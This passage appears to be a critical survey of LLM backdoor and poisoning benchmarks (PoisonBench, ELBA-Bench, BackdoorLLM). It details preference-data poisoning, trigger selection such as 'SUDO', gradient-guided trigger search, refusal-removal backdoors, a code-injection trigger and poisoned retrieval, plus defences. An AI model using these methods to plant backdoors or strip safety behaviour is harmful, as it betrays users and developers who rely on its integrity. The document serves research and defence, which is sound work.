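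$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy's probability for the same answer, $\beta$ sets the strength of the signal, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more likely or the worse answer becomes less likely. An attacker needs the model to start writing the better answer, but the formula doesn't require this.

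### Two ways to poison a pair

Content injection makes the model mention one of four names or topics: Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Fu and colleagues used HH-RLHF, the Anthropic preference dataset that Rando and Tramèr also used, and had GPT-4o-mini slightly revise some preferred answers to include the name or topic. In one example, the user asks how long it takes to get from New York to California, and in the edited answer the assistant asks whether the user means travelling in a Tesla. The attacker adds "What do you think?" to the end of the prompt and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. The poisoned pairs make up 3% of the training set (about 4,800 of 160,800).

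Alignment deterioration needs no new text. It uses UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate scores for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The attacker picks one of these qualities, adds the same trigger to the prompt and swaps the labels, so that the answer that is worse on that quality becomes the preferred one. To keep the swap hard to notice, Fu and colleagues ranked all pairs by

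$$\big[r_d(a)-r_d(b)\big]-\big|r(a)-r(b)\big|$$

where $a$ is the better answer on quality $d$, $b$ is the worse one, $r_d$ is the score on that quality and $r$ is the overall score. They poisoned the top 5%, or 3,098 pairs. In the pairs for helpfulness, the two answers differ by almost two points on a five-point helpfulness scale, but by only 0.2 in an overall score of about 14.

### Content injection on 22 models

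For content injection, the attack success (AS) score is the poisoned model's rate of mentions with the trigger minus the clean copy's. On the 8,552 test prompts, the poisoned Qwen-1.5-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, named Tesla 5,546 times and its clean copy twice:

$$\text{AS}=\frac{5546-2}{8552}=64.83\%$$

Its stealth score of 99.45% means that, without the trigger, the poisoned model named Tesla in about 47 more answers than the clean copy did. The trigger effect is therefore 64.3 points, almost the same as the AS.

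Averaged over the four targets, the scores range from 0.67% for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.90% for Qwen-1.5-14B. Fu and colleagues give the top score as 81.34 in their text, which is the AS multiplied by the stealth score. The mean over the 22 models is 28.8% and the median is 21%. Model families with more than one size show no common trend as size increases.

| Family | Average AS at each size, in per cent |
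|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B: 7.95; 1.5B: 29.23; 3B: 15.66; 7B: 31.00; 14B: 78.27; 32B: 54.03 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4B: 36.80; 14B: 81.90 |
| Llama-2 | 7B: 66.87; 13B: 11.97 |
| OLMo | 1B: 9.74; 7B: 15.04 |
| Gemma-2 | 2B: 10.63; 9B: 8.94 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B: 2.30; 9B: 0.67 |

The table supports Fu and colleagues' conclusion that scaling up does not by itself make a model more resistant. But the four scores behind each average differ too much to support a ranking of the model families. Llama-2-7B scored 95.91% for Trump and 4.26% for Tesla, and Mistral scored 86.06% for Starbucks and 4.16% for Tesla. Fu and colleagues suggest that such gaps may be explained by how often a target appears in ordinary answers. But Starbucks, which the clean models hardly ever mention, was on average about as easy to plant as Trump, whom they mention most.

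For a few models, much of the AS does not depend on the trigger. Llama-2-13B has an average AS of 11.97% and a stealth score of 92.77%, so 7.2 of the 12 points appear without the trigger and the trigger effect is under 5 points. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, has an AS of 3.59% and a trigger effect of about 0.9 points. Its poisoned versions mention the targets slightly more often with or without the trigger, and have almost no backdoor.

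Where the attack worked well, it also made the answers worse. GPT-4o-mini compared each model's answers to 100 triggered prompts with the preferred answers in the dataset. The clean Qwen-1.5-14B won 58% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 63% on harmlessness, while the version poisoned to promote Trump won 26% and 30%. Those drops are larger than the margin of error, which is about ten points with 100 prompts.

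### A weak trigger by design

"What do you think?" is a natural way to end a message, which makes the trigger hard to spot and hard for a model to learn. Fu and colleagues tried seven other triggers for the Tesla attack on two models.

| Trigger | AS on Llama-3-8B | AS on Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" | 96.57 | 99.36 |
| "energy saving mode" | 93.62 | 99.54 |
| "take a nap" | 84.53 | 95.64 |
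| "think" | 56.81 | 87.66 |
| "....." | 20.57 | 1.87 |
| "please" | 6.71 | 3.41 |
| "What do you think?" | 5.61 | 64.83 |
| ":)" | 5.09 | 48.26 |

Triggers that don't fit their surroundings worked best, as "BadMagic" did for steering in BackdoorLLM. A likely reason is that some clean prompts already contain "please" or end by asking for an opinion, and those examples teach the model to answer normally. Llama-3-8B looks nearly immune to the Tesla attack in the main table but is almost fully vulnerable when the attacker uses "SUDO" as the trigger. The low scores among the 22 models come from testing one inconspicuous phrase, and an attacker willing to use an odd string could probably do much better on many of them.

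### Swapped answers

For alignment deterioration, Fu and colleagues replace frequencies with the average score $r_d$ that ArmoRM, an open reward model, gives the answers on the chosen quality:

$$\text{AS}=r_d^{\text{clean}}-r_d^{\text{trigger}},\qquad \text{stealth}=1-\big|r_d^{\text{no trigger}}-r_d^{\text{clean}}\big|$$

An AS of 48 now means that the trigger lowered quality by 48 points, not that 48% of the answers were bad, so AS does not measure the two kinds of attack on a common scale.

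Averaged over the 22 models, the attack lowered helpfulness by 42.8 points, instruction-following by 36.9, truthfulness by 11.9 and honesty by 5.3. Fu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that truthfulness and honesty are more robust. The poisoned data suggest another explanation. In the paper's example for honesty, a user asks for a summary of a made-up book, and the poison rewards an answer that supplies a plot over one that points out that no such book exists. In the example for truthfulness, the user asks for an implausible answer to "How often was he born?", and the poison rewards "a thousand times a day" over "once". Both rewarded answers do what the user wanted. If many of the 3,098 pairs are like this, they teach the model very little about lying.

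The models differ much less than they did for content injection, with average losses from 13.06 points for OLMo-1B to 33.49 for Qwen-2.5-32B. Yi-1.5-9B, which content injection barely affected, lost 26.89 points, slightly more than the mean of 24.2, so it is not generally immune to poisoned preferences. Part of the increase with model size comes from the scoring, because a better model has more quality to lose. On helpfulness, the Qwen-2.5 models lost from 35.65 points at 0.5B to 53.05 at 14B, but every size up to 14B lost 75% to 82% of the clean copy's score.

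### How the effect grows with the poisoning rate

To see how much poison an attack needs, Fu and colleagues varied the rate $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the target's frequency $f$. They did this for Tesla and Trump on three models. For Tesla on Qwen-1.5-14B the result was

$$\log f=153.99\,r-7.36$$

which means that each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.7. Over the six fits the factor ranges from 1.8 to 6.2, and the fit is close in most of them ($R^2$ of 0.97 or more in four, 0.89 and 0.71 in the others).

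*PoisonBench* concludes that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially, but its own equation implies nearly the opposite. With no poison, the equation predicts that Tesla will appear in 0.064% of answers, or about five of the 8,552. At 0.1% poison, the predicted share is 0.074%, or one more answer. At 1%, which takes some 1,600 doctored pairs, it is 0.3%. An exponential curve that starts this low stays nearly flat at low poison rates and then climbs steeply, which looks more like the threshold that Rando and Tramèr found. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on reward models, cites DPO experiments by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which 0.5% poison was enough for a harmful backdoor, so the rate needed probably depends a good deal on the attack's goal and on which pairs the attacker picks.

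The fitted lines also disagree with the suite's main table. At 3% poison, the Qwen equation predicts Tesla in 6.5% of answers, whereas the main table implies 64.85%. For Trump on Llama-3-8B, the equation predicts an impossible 189%. At 5% poison, three of the six lines exceed 100%. The fits must therefore rest mostly on lower poison rates, or else separate runs of the same attack gave very different results. The finding is best read as describing how the effect begins to grow, and it doesn't reliably predict the effect of 3% poison.

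### Years and phrases outside the training data

Fu and colleagues next examined whether a backdoor responds to triggers absent from training. They put "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025" on the 3% of pairs that were poisoned, and "Current year: 2022" or "Current year: 2023" on all the clean ones. They then tested the models on those four years, plus two earlier and two later ones. The scores are for helpfulness.

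| Year in the prompt | In training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | no | 62.96 | 62.72 |
| 2021 | no | 62.99 | 62.66 |
| 2022 | clean | 62.98 | 62.93 |
| 2023 | clean | 63.18 | 63.12 |
| 2024 | poisoned | 27.46 | 18.82 |
| 2025 | poisoned | 27.20 | 17.93 |
| 2026 | no | 28.22 | 18.69 |
| 2027 | no | 32.08 | 18.65 |

Both tested models learned a cutoff between 2023 and 2024 and applied it to earlier and later years. A model that had memorized "2024" and "2025" would have behaved normally in 2026, and one that reacted to any unfamiliar year would have failed in 2020. Li and colleagues blamed the number in the trigger for the weakness of BackdoorLLM's Sleeper attack, but a number worked well here, where the training data forced the model to read it. A parallel test with software versions, clean for v0.8 and v0.9 and poisoned for v1.1 and v1.2, gave a similar result, but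 the first digit alone separates those two groups.

The models learned from labelled examples that later dates go with worse answers. The experiment did not require them to infer whether they were in training or to have goals. Fu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call it a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, the idea that a model could behave well in training and differently once deployed.

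Rewording the trigger weakened the backdoor but did not always disable it. On Llama-3-8B, "What do you think?" lowered helpfulness by 47.96 points, "What are your thoughts?" by 19.21 and "How do you see it?" by 2.39. *GREAT* (2025), which builds backdoors around emotional language, claims to be the first study of unseen triggers in models trained on human feedback. Fu and colleagues had already tested reworded triggers, though with DPO and a few hand-picked phrases.

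### Other training methods and defences

Fu and colleagues also compared DPO with four other preference-learning methods in attacks on the helpfulness and harmlessness of Llama-2-7B. The average AS was 29.96 for DPO and between 27.56 and 28.59 for three of the others. One of those three, rDPO, corrects for labels that are wrong at random, which helps little against labels that are wrong only when the trigger is present.

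The lowest AS, 22.69, belongs to IPO, which stops rewarding the model once the gap between two answers reaches a set size. Fu and colleagues call IPO the most resilient method, but it also has the worst stealth score on helpfulness, 78.64%, because the poisoned model's helpfulness differed from its clean copy's by 21 points even without the trigger. The stealth formula uses an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether helpfulness rose or fell. If it fell, as seems likely, the trigger lowered it by only about 8 more points. IPO would then have a weaker backdoor, but most of the damage would affect every user, with or without the trigger.

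Superfilter, one of the two defences in the suite, kept only the 10% of the preference data with the best instruction-following scores. It cut the AS for helpfulness from 47.96 to 8.44 on Llama-3-8B and from 50.20 to 6.38 on Qwen-1.5-14B. Fu and colleagues don't say how many poisoned pairs got through, so the filter may have caught the poison or just left too little of it to matter. The other defence, Llama Guard, screens answers for dangerous content. It changed almost nothing, since an unhelpful answer isn't dangerous.

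Two further methods are meant to remove the backdoor after training. One fine-tunes the model on triggered prompts with normal answers, and the other trains it to avoid the poisoned answers. Both reduced mentions of the four targets to a few in most cases, from as many as 8,340. Few developers would know the trigger, which the first method requires, or have the poisoned data, which the second requires. The second also suppressed ordinary mentions of Trump in Llama-3-8B, which appeared in 36 of the clean model's answers and none of the repaired model's.

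### What preference attacks measure

Attacks on instruction tuning train the model to write a given answer, while attacks on preference data only teach it which of two answers is better. PoisonBench therefore measures how much the learned preference changes what the model writes. Fu and colleagues tested content injection at both stages on three models. Phi-2 went from an AS of 3.59% with poisoned preferences to 86.40% with poisoned fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B from 42.52% to 95.33%, and Qwen-1.5-14B from 81.90% to 96.69%. The models differed much less after poisoned fine-tuning, so all three could learn the trigger, but they differed in how much they learned from preference pairs.

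In October 2026, Yixin Wu and colleagues isolated the gap between ranking a poisoned answer higher and writing it, in an appendix to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. They reused PoisonBench's two stages with 10% poisoned pairs, in which the preferred answer takes a negative view of AI and the rejected one gives similar information without it. DPO raised the share of training pairs in which the model gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than the rejected one from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia-2.8B, and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. But when the two models answered new prompts about AI, the negative view appeared in only 30% and 7% of their answers. Supervised fine-tuning in the same paper, on other tasks and models, reached 82% to 100%. The DPO formula allows a model to rank one answer far above another and still write neither, because both can be improbable compared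 with everything else it might write. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once, so the difference between 30% and 7% is less certain than the gap between ranking and writing.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025), which studies attackers who can only give feedback on a chatbot's answers, reports a similarly small effect. When 10% of 2,000 preference pairs were poisoned, the planted content appeared in 5% of open-ended answers after DPO. A theoretical paper, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), argues that preference data is hard to poison because a choice between two answers affects the final model less directly and less predictably than a numerical reward does.

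Preference training also comes late in a model's development, which can favour the attacker. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the instruction-tuning data produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but a round of clean DPO then deactivated it. If the preference data itself is poisoned, that clean round doesn't happen. Later training doesn't always remove a backdoor, though, and the *Sleeper Agents* models kept theirs through several kinds of safety training.

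*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) tests a defence against poisoned training data that splits the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every token of the answer. Changing one training example affects one shard and so at most one vote, which can narrow the leader's margin over the runner-up by two. If the leader is at least $2k+1$ votes ahead, no change to $k$ examples can overturn it. In practical backdoor tests, voting cut attack success from between 40% and 48% to below 6%. The guarantee does not cover this measured drop, and it fails once an attacker has enough poisoned examples to reach most of the shards. The defence is also slow, since every model must run for every answer.

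Their guarantees were substantially stronger for supervised fine-tuning than for DPO, while Fu and colleagues found poison more potent in fine-tuning. The two findings seem to conflict because they measure different things. A guarantee covers the worst change any attacker could make, and depends on how firmly the separately trained models agree. Fu and colleagues measured how well one particular attack worked on a single model.

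## February 2025: ELBA-Bench and attacks by light fine-tuning or by prompt alone

PoisonBench tests one style of poisoning on 22 models. ELBA-Bench, which Liu and colleagues at universities in Wuhan, Singapore and Beijing released four months later, compares 12 attack methods on 12 models and 18 datasets. The open models have 7 to 33 billion parameters and come from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Falcon, Baichuan and Vicuna families. The suite also includes models available only as paid services, such as GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude 3. Twelve of the datasets test classification or reasoning, three test question answering, and the rest supply harmful requests, code requests and ordinary instructions.

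ELBA-Bench reports clean accuracy and stealth, which Liu and colleagues found lacking in BackdoorLLM. It includes no defences, which they list as a limitation. They also left out attacks on pre-training because few attackers can reach pre-training data.

### Changing the weights or changing the prompt

Seven of the attacks fine-tune the model with LoRA or QLoRA, a variant that compresses the original weights to 4 bits each so that training needs less memory. The attacker then distributes the altered model. The other five attacks leave the model unchanged and alter the text around the user's question, such as the instructions, the worked examples or the documents that a search system retrieves.

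Gradient-guided backdoor trigger learning (GBTL) belongs to the fine-tuning group. Most attackers pick a trigger by hand, but Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, compute one. They look for a token $\delta$ that already pushes the model towards the wanted answer $y_T$ when it stands at the end of an input. With a task instruction $I$ and a batch of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the search is

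$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(I;\,x_i+\delta),\,y_T\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its answer lies from $y_T$. Testing every token in the vocabulary would take far too many runs, so the attacker estimates the effect of each. The model represents token $\delta$ as a vector $e_\delta$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector, then replacing $\delta$ with $\delta'$ changes the loss by about

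$$(e_{\delta'}-e_{\delta})\cdot g$$

The attacker shortlists the tokens with the best estimates, tests a random subset of them on the model, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. Repeating the cycle refines the trigger, and the random draw helps the search avoid getting stuck. The attacker then adds the trigger to about 40 training examples, 1% of the set, before the model is fine-tuned. Their labels stay the same, so a person checking the data would find no wrong answers. The attacker needs loss values and gradients from the model, which a closed service doesn't provide.

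The search did not always find a better trigger than a hand-picked string. Qiang and colleagues measured the share of negative SST-2 film reviews that a poisoned model still recognized as negative when the trigger was present. Flan-T5-3B, a Google model, recognized 97.6% with the string "cf" and 8.0% with the learned trigger. Llama-2-7B recognized 3.1% with "cf" and 16.1% with the learned trigger, so the plain string was the more effective trigger for that model.

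ICLAttack plants a backdoor through the prompt alone. In *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker writes the worked examples a service puts before each user's question. If the task is to label film reviews, the attacker adds the sentence "I watched this 3D movie." to some of the negative examples, which keep their correct label. When a user's review contains the sentence, the model continues the pattern and answers "negative". On the OPT family of open models, the attack succeeded on 95.0% of test inputs whose true label was not the target, averaged over three datasets.

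They also tried a version that puts the trigger in the wording of the prompt template, so the attack works whatever the user writes. ELBA-Bench uses the version with the added sentence.

The instruction backdoor attack (IBA) is simpler still. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, consider custom chatbots whose builders keep their instructions secret. The builder adds a line to the instructions saying that any sentence containing a certain word belongs to the target class. Because the prompt states the rule, the model doesn't have to learn it.

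Altered weights affect anyone who downloads the model, while a poisoned prompt affects only users of the service that contains it. An attacker usually has only one kind of access, so a higher success rate for one type of attack doesn't make it the better choice.

### The measures the suite adds

The false trigger rate measures how often a false trigger works, but it also counts ordinary mistakes. A model that misclassifies 8% of hateful tweets as normal will have a false trigger rate of about 8% on the Twitter dataset even if the false trigger does nothing, so only the excess over the model's usual error rate can be attributed to the false trigger.

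The refusal rate applies to harmful requests. The pass rate is the share of clean code requests for which a GPT model judges the code correct without running it.

The two measures of stealth come from Huang and colleagues' study of composite triggers. They compare an input $x$ with the same input after the trigger $\tau$ has gone in:

$$\Delta_e=1-\cos\big(e(x\oplus\tau),\,e(x)\big),\qquad \Delta_p=\text{perplexity}(x\oplus\tau)-\text{perplexity}(x)$$

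Here $e$ turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning. Low values suggest that a filter would have trouble spotting the trigger. But perplexity change depends heavily on text length. In Huang and colleagues' measurements, adding one common word to a short instruction about hateful tweets raised perplexity by 374, and adding two raised it by 783.

In ELBA-Bench, the single-word triggers of BadNets and GBTL caused the smallest and steadiest changes, and longer or scattered triggers did worse. Neither measure shows whether a trigger looks suspicious to a person. For example, Liu and colleagues' version of virtual prompt injection (VPI) for the code task used the trigger `You MUST insert "print("pwned!")" somewhere in the Python code`, which a reader would notice at once, however fluent it is.

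### Classification with Llama-2-7B-Chat

Liu and colleagues' February 2025 preprint refers to an appendix but doesn't contain one. The version in the July 2025 ACL proceedings adds the appendix and a link to the code, and keeps the main tables and claims. The appendix lists the triggers and gives a poisoning rate of 10% for classification tasks and 20% for code tasks. Each cell below shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), in per cent. The first four attacks use only the prompt.

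| Attack | Trigger | SST-2 | SMS spam | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLAttack | "I watched this 3D movie" | 87.00 / 43.50 | 56.75 / 74.00 | 88.88 / 22.50 | 79.57 / 10.64 |
| IBA | "cf" | 83.50 / 100.00 | 79.50 / 100.00 | 79.00 / 97.60 | 72.93 / 50.43 |
| DecodeTrust | One word | 89.50 / 92.25 | 80.25 / 74.50 | 91.13 / 27.13 | 74.57 / 10.36 |
| BadChain | A string of symbols | 89.00 / 69.75 | 81.25 / 52.50 | 82.13 / 32.38 | 78.50 / 18.88 |
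| BadNets | "cf" | 93.75 / 51.50 | 95.75 / 54.00 | 95.12 / 27.38 | 97.64 / 7.93 |
| GBTL | "Options" | 93.25 / 100.00 | 54.75 / 100.00 | 95.00 / 99.62 | 97.86 / 99.79 |
| CBA | "instantly" and "exactly" | 92.50 / 55.25 | 96.00 / 95.00 | 95.62 / 99.75 | 97.50 / 100.00 |
| UBA | "practice makes perfect" | 92.50 / 81.50 | 68.00 / 100.00 | 94.88 / 98.38 | 97.29 / 99.50 |
| TPLLM | A sentence at each end | 92.25 / 57.75 | 94.50 / 100.00 | 95.62 / 31.62 | 97.71 / 98.50 |
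| VPI | "discussing Joe Biden" | 92.75 / 81.50 | 92.75 / 80.25 | 95.00 / 100.00 | 96.86 / 99.79 |
| ITBA | A whole instruction | 93.00 / 100.00 | 97.25 / 100.00 | 95.25 / 100.00 | 97.71 / 100.00 |

Chance is about 50% on SST-2 and SMS, 25% on AG News and 7% on DBpedia. Zhang and colleagues report these levels beside their results, but ELBA-Bench does not.

Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning attacks "consistently outperform" prompt attacks in classification. This is wrong on SST-2, where the four prompt attacks average 76.4% and the seven fine-tuning attacks 75.4%. IBA, a prompt attack, scores 100% there, level with GBTL and ITBA and above the other five fine-tuning attacks, two of which (BadNets at 51.50% and CBA at 55.25%) are close to chance. The claim holds better on the other datasets, where fine-tuning attacks average 89.9% against 75.3% for prompt attacks on SMS, 79.5% against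 44.9% on AG News and 86.5% against 22.6% on DBpedia. These averages depend on which attacks the suite includes, since IBA does far better than the other prompt attacks. Liu and colleagues are more careful in their text than in their headline claim, referring to "the majority of scenarios".

IBA needs a model that follows instructions. On Falcon-7B, its ASR on SST-2 was 21.00% and its clean accuracy was 5.25%. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50% accuracy, so the model evidently seldom answered with either label.

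Clean accuracy is higher after fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues say that these attacks barely degrade the model's performance. Readers can't check this because the classification tables have no row for an unattacked model. Fine-tuning on labelled film reviews should raise accuracy on film reviews with or without poison, so the attacked models need to be compared with models fine-tuned on clean data, which Qiang and colleagues included.

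BadNets' failure on SST-2 is also hard to attribute to the method. Qiang and colleagues used the same string, "cf", as a baseline, and 40 poisoned examples made Llama-2-7B misclassify nearly all negative reviews. If the suite's 10% refers to its 400 training sentences, the suite also used 40 poisoned examples. Qiang and colleagues' training set was about ten times as large, and their target label was "positive" instead of "negative", but neither difference obviously explains a drop from near-total success to none.

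Scores also vary widely between models in the same family. On AG News, BadNets rises from 27.38% on Llama-2-7B to 100% on the 13B version, while on DBpedia, TPLLM falls from 98.50% to 7.86%. The suite gives a single figure for each combination, so readers can't tell how much of this variation is due to chance.

### What the GBTL claim leaves out

With Llama-2-7B-Chat, GBTL reaches about 95% clean accuracy and 99% ASR on three of the four datasets. Liu and colleagues report these results for all four, but clean accuracy on SMS, a spam detection task, is 54.75%, where random guessing would get 50%.

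The ASR of 100% on SMS is therefore nearly meaningless. The target label is "Legitimate", and half of the 400 test messages are spam. If the model still recognized every legitimate message, it caught only 19 of the 200 spam messages and gave the attacker's label to 381 of the 400 without any trigger, so the trigger effect would be less than 5 points. The same accuracy would also fit a model that called almost everything spam until it saw the trigger. This is less likely, because on Falcon-7B, where GBTL's clean accuracy on SMS was 53.75%, the false trigger rate was 86.50%, meaning that model called most spam legitimate without the right trigger.

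The GBTL rows also cover only one learned trigger, "Options". According to the appendix, Liu and colleagues learned it on SST-2 and reused it for every other task. It worked well on AG News and DBpedia with Llama-2-7B, but a word learned to produce one sentiment label has no special connection to news topics. The comparison with the BadNets trigger, "cf", may also reflect a difference in tuning method. GBTL used QLoRA, but the appendix says in one place that BadNets used LoRA and in another that it used QLoRA. On Falcon-7B, "Options" scored only 51.59% on SST-2, the dataset it was learned on.

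The appendix combines clean accuracy and ASR into one score for each combination and averages the scores over models and datasets:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{0.3/\text{clean accuracy}+0.7/\text{ASR}}$$

On a two-class test, a model that always gives the target label has a clean accuracy of 50% and an ASR of 100%, for a score of 76.9. TPLLM's average is lower, at 73.29. ITBA ranks first with 95.12 and the composite attack CBA second with 91.88. IBA, at 82.74, ranks above two of the fine-tuning attacks. The score ignores false triggers, and counting them would change the assessment of CBA most.

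### A backdoor that fires on half its trigger

CBA is meant to fire only when both of its trigger words are present. On the Twitter dataset, where the model classifies tweets as hateful or normal, CBA on Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 100% but a false trigger rate of 99%, so an incomplete trigger activated the backdoor almost every time. The model's clean accuracy was 92.50%, so it could still tell hateful tweets from normal ones when the prompt contained no trigger words. For the other attacks with a reported false trigger rate, it ranged from 8.75% to 11.25%, about what ordinary errors would produce.

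On Mistral-7B, CBA had a false trigger rate of 100% on four of the six classification datasets, with clean accuracies of 93% or more. On the Emotion dataset, Liu and colleagues measured a false trigger rate of 33.75% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, whereas Huang and colleagues had reported a rate below 2.06% with the first Llama-7B. The most likely reason is that Huang and colleagues included negative examples in their training data, which ELBA-Bench's appendix doesn't mention. Liu and colleagues therefore probably tested CBA without these examples, which make it a composite attack. BackdoorLLM's version seems to lack them too.

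A user could trigger such a backdoor accidentally by typing "exactly" in an ordinary message, and a tester would also find it more easily. An ASR of 100% doesn't reflect either weakness.

Liu and colleagues conclude more broadly that phrases and sentences are more prone to false triggering than single words. Their example is UBA, which uses "practice makes perfect" and had a false trigger rate of 84.00% on Emotion with Llama-2-7B-Chat. But length alone doesn't explain the pattern, since TPLLM, which puts a full sentence at each end of the input, had a rate of 13.00% on the same test, lower than the 29.25% for BadNets with its two-letter trigger. The definition also doesn't specify which invalid triggers count, and a false trigger that closely resembles the true one is a harder test than a random word.

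### Harmful requests and code

For refusal removal, Liu and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer, 70 without the trigger and with a refusal, and 330 ordinary instructions. They tested on 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, and a language model judged the answers under written rules. An answer that only promises help doesn't count as a success, but detailed harmful content does, even after a short disclaimer. These rules deal with the main errors of counting refusal phrases.

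The refusal rate needs some interpretation. Liu and colleagues define it as the rate on poisoned samples, meaning samples with the trigger. That can't be right, because TPLLM has a refusal rate of 97.50% and an ASR of 87.00%, and a model can't refuse 97.5% of requests while answering 87% of them harmfully. The refusal rate almost certainly describes harmful requests without the trigger. If so, it fills part of the gap left by the missing ASR without the trigger, because a refusal can't also be a harmful answer:

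$$\text{trigger effect}\ \ge\ \text{ASR}-(100-\text{refusal rate})$$

The table applies this to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last two columns come from the code task, in which the attacker wants the model to add to its Python code a line that prints "pwned!". For this task, Liu and colleagues trained on 560 clean requests and 140 poisoned ones.

| Attack | Refusal rate | ASR on AdvBench | Least trigger effect (points) | Pass rate on code | ASR on code |
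|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.50 | 44.00 | 40.5 | 58.33 | 22.67 |
| GBTL | 96.50 | 27.50 | 24.0 | 47.33 | 45.00 |
| CBA | 87.50 | 69.00 | 56.5 | 61.67 | 65.00 |
| UBA | 90.50 | 85.50 | 76.0 | 70.67 | 90.67 |
| TPLLM | 97.50 | 87.00 | 84.5 | 41.33 | 74.67 |
| VPI | 94.25 | 14.75 | 9.0 | 55.00 | 96.37 |

TPLLM has the strongest backdoor on AdvBench, and the models it attacks still refuse almost as often as before when the trigger is absent. GBTL is weak here. On all seven models tested, its learned trigger "Options" had a lower ASR than the plain "cf" of BadNets, by between 6 points (Falcon-7B) and 57.5 points (Mistral-7B). GBTL learned "Options" on film reviews, and the trigger evidently doesn't transfer to harmful requests.

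Liu and colleagues infer that longer triggers work better when the model writes free text. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat support this, since UBA and TPLLM score well above the single-word triggers on both tasks. On Mistral-7B the advantage almost disappears. BadNets scores 90.50% on AdvBench, against 89.00% for UBA and 93.00% for TPLLM, and ties with TPLLM at 88.67% on code.

VPI has the highest ASR on code, 96.37%, but this is the least informative result in that column because the trigger is a line saying that the model must insert the print statement. An untouched model might well do the same when given that line, and the suite doesn't test this. VPI is the weakest attack on AdvBench, where its trigger, "bypass security mechanisms", only suggests what the attacker wants.

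The pass rates also lack a baseline from a clean-trained model, so a reader can't tell how much, if at all, each attack lowered them. TPLLM's 41.33% is much lower than UBA's 70.67%, which could mean that TPLLM's training damaged the model's coding.

### Question answering with retrieved documents

The fifth prompt attack, PoisonedRAG, plants false texts in the collection that a question-answering system searches. The system retrieves them and passes them to the model, which repeats the false answer. On 100 factual questions from each of three datasets, PoisonedRAG's ASR was between 90% and 99% on every model. Liu and colleagues count 27 combinations of model and dataset, but the results for Vicuna-13B and Vicuna-33B are identical in all twelve cells, which cover four attacks, so one set was probably copied from the other by mistake.

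On one of these datasets, IBA reached an ASR of 97% with Claude 3 and 53% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Liu and colleagues describe the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat as failing completely. But these questions have no fixed list of labels, so a model is very unlikely to give the attacker's chosen wrong answer by chance, and an ASR of 53% means the attack worked on about half the questions.

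## May 2025: BackdoorLLM adds seven defences

ELBA-Bench includes no defences, and the first version of BackdoorLLM tested only one, a GPT-4 judge. The revised version keeps the judge and adds six defences: fine-tuning on clean data, pruning, 4-bit quantisation, a search over sampling temperatures, CleanGen and CROW.

BackdoorLLM tested each defence separately against the five data-poisoning attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, once for targeted refusal and once for refusal removal. It left out BadEdit, TA² and BadChain because public defences against such attacks are scarce. That is a weak reason to leave out BadEdit, since anyone can fine-tune, prune or quantise an edited model just like a poisoned one.

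### What each defence does

The GPT-4 judge defence does not change the model. The operator asks GPT-4 whether a prompt contains a backdoor trigger and blocks the prompts it flags. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 struggled to spot backdoored prompts for targeted refusal. This is unsurprising, because "BadMagic" in the middle of a request for a summary looks like a typo, and the model's answer is a polite apology. Refusal removal is easier for a judge because the request itself is harmful, but GPT-4 might flag the same request without the trigger, in which case it has detected a harmful request rather than a backdoor.

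The fine-tuning defence tries to overwrite the planted behaviour. Li and colleagues trained the backdoored model on 100 clean pairs of instruction and answer from the Alpaca data for three passes, or 300 examples counting repeats, at a learning rate of 0.0001. The attacker had trained much more heavily for refusal removal, using 800 examples for five passes, or 4,000 counting repeats, at a peak learning rate twice as high.

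Pruning sets some weights to zero, in the hope that the backdoor depends on weights that ordinary text doesn't need. The suite uses a method called Wanda, which scores the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ as

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert$ measures how large input $j$ is over a sample of ordinary text, here from Wikipedia. In every block of eight weights, the four with the lowest scores become zero, so half of the weights go. The sample contains no triggers, and a weight that matters only for the trigger should therefore score low. The weakness of this idea is that a LoRA attack plants the backdoor by shifting nearly every weight in a matrix slightly, including weights that ordinary text uses all the time. There may be no idle weights to remove.

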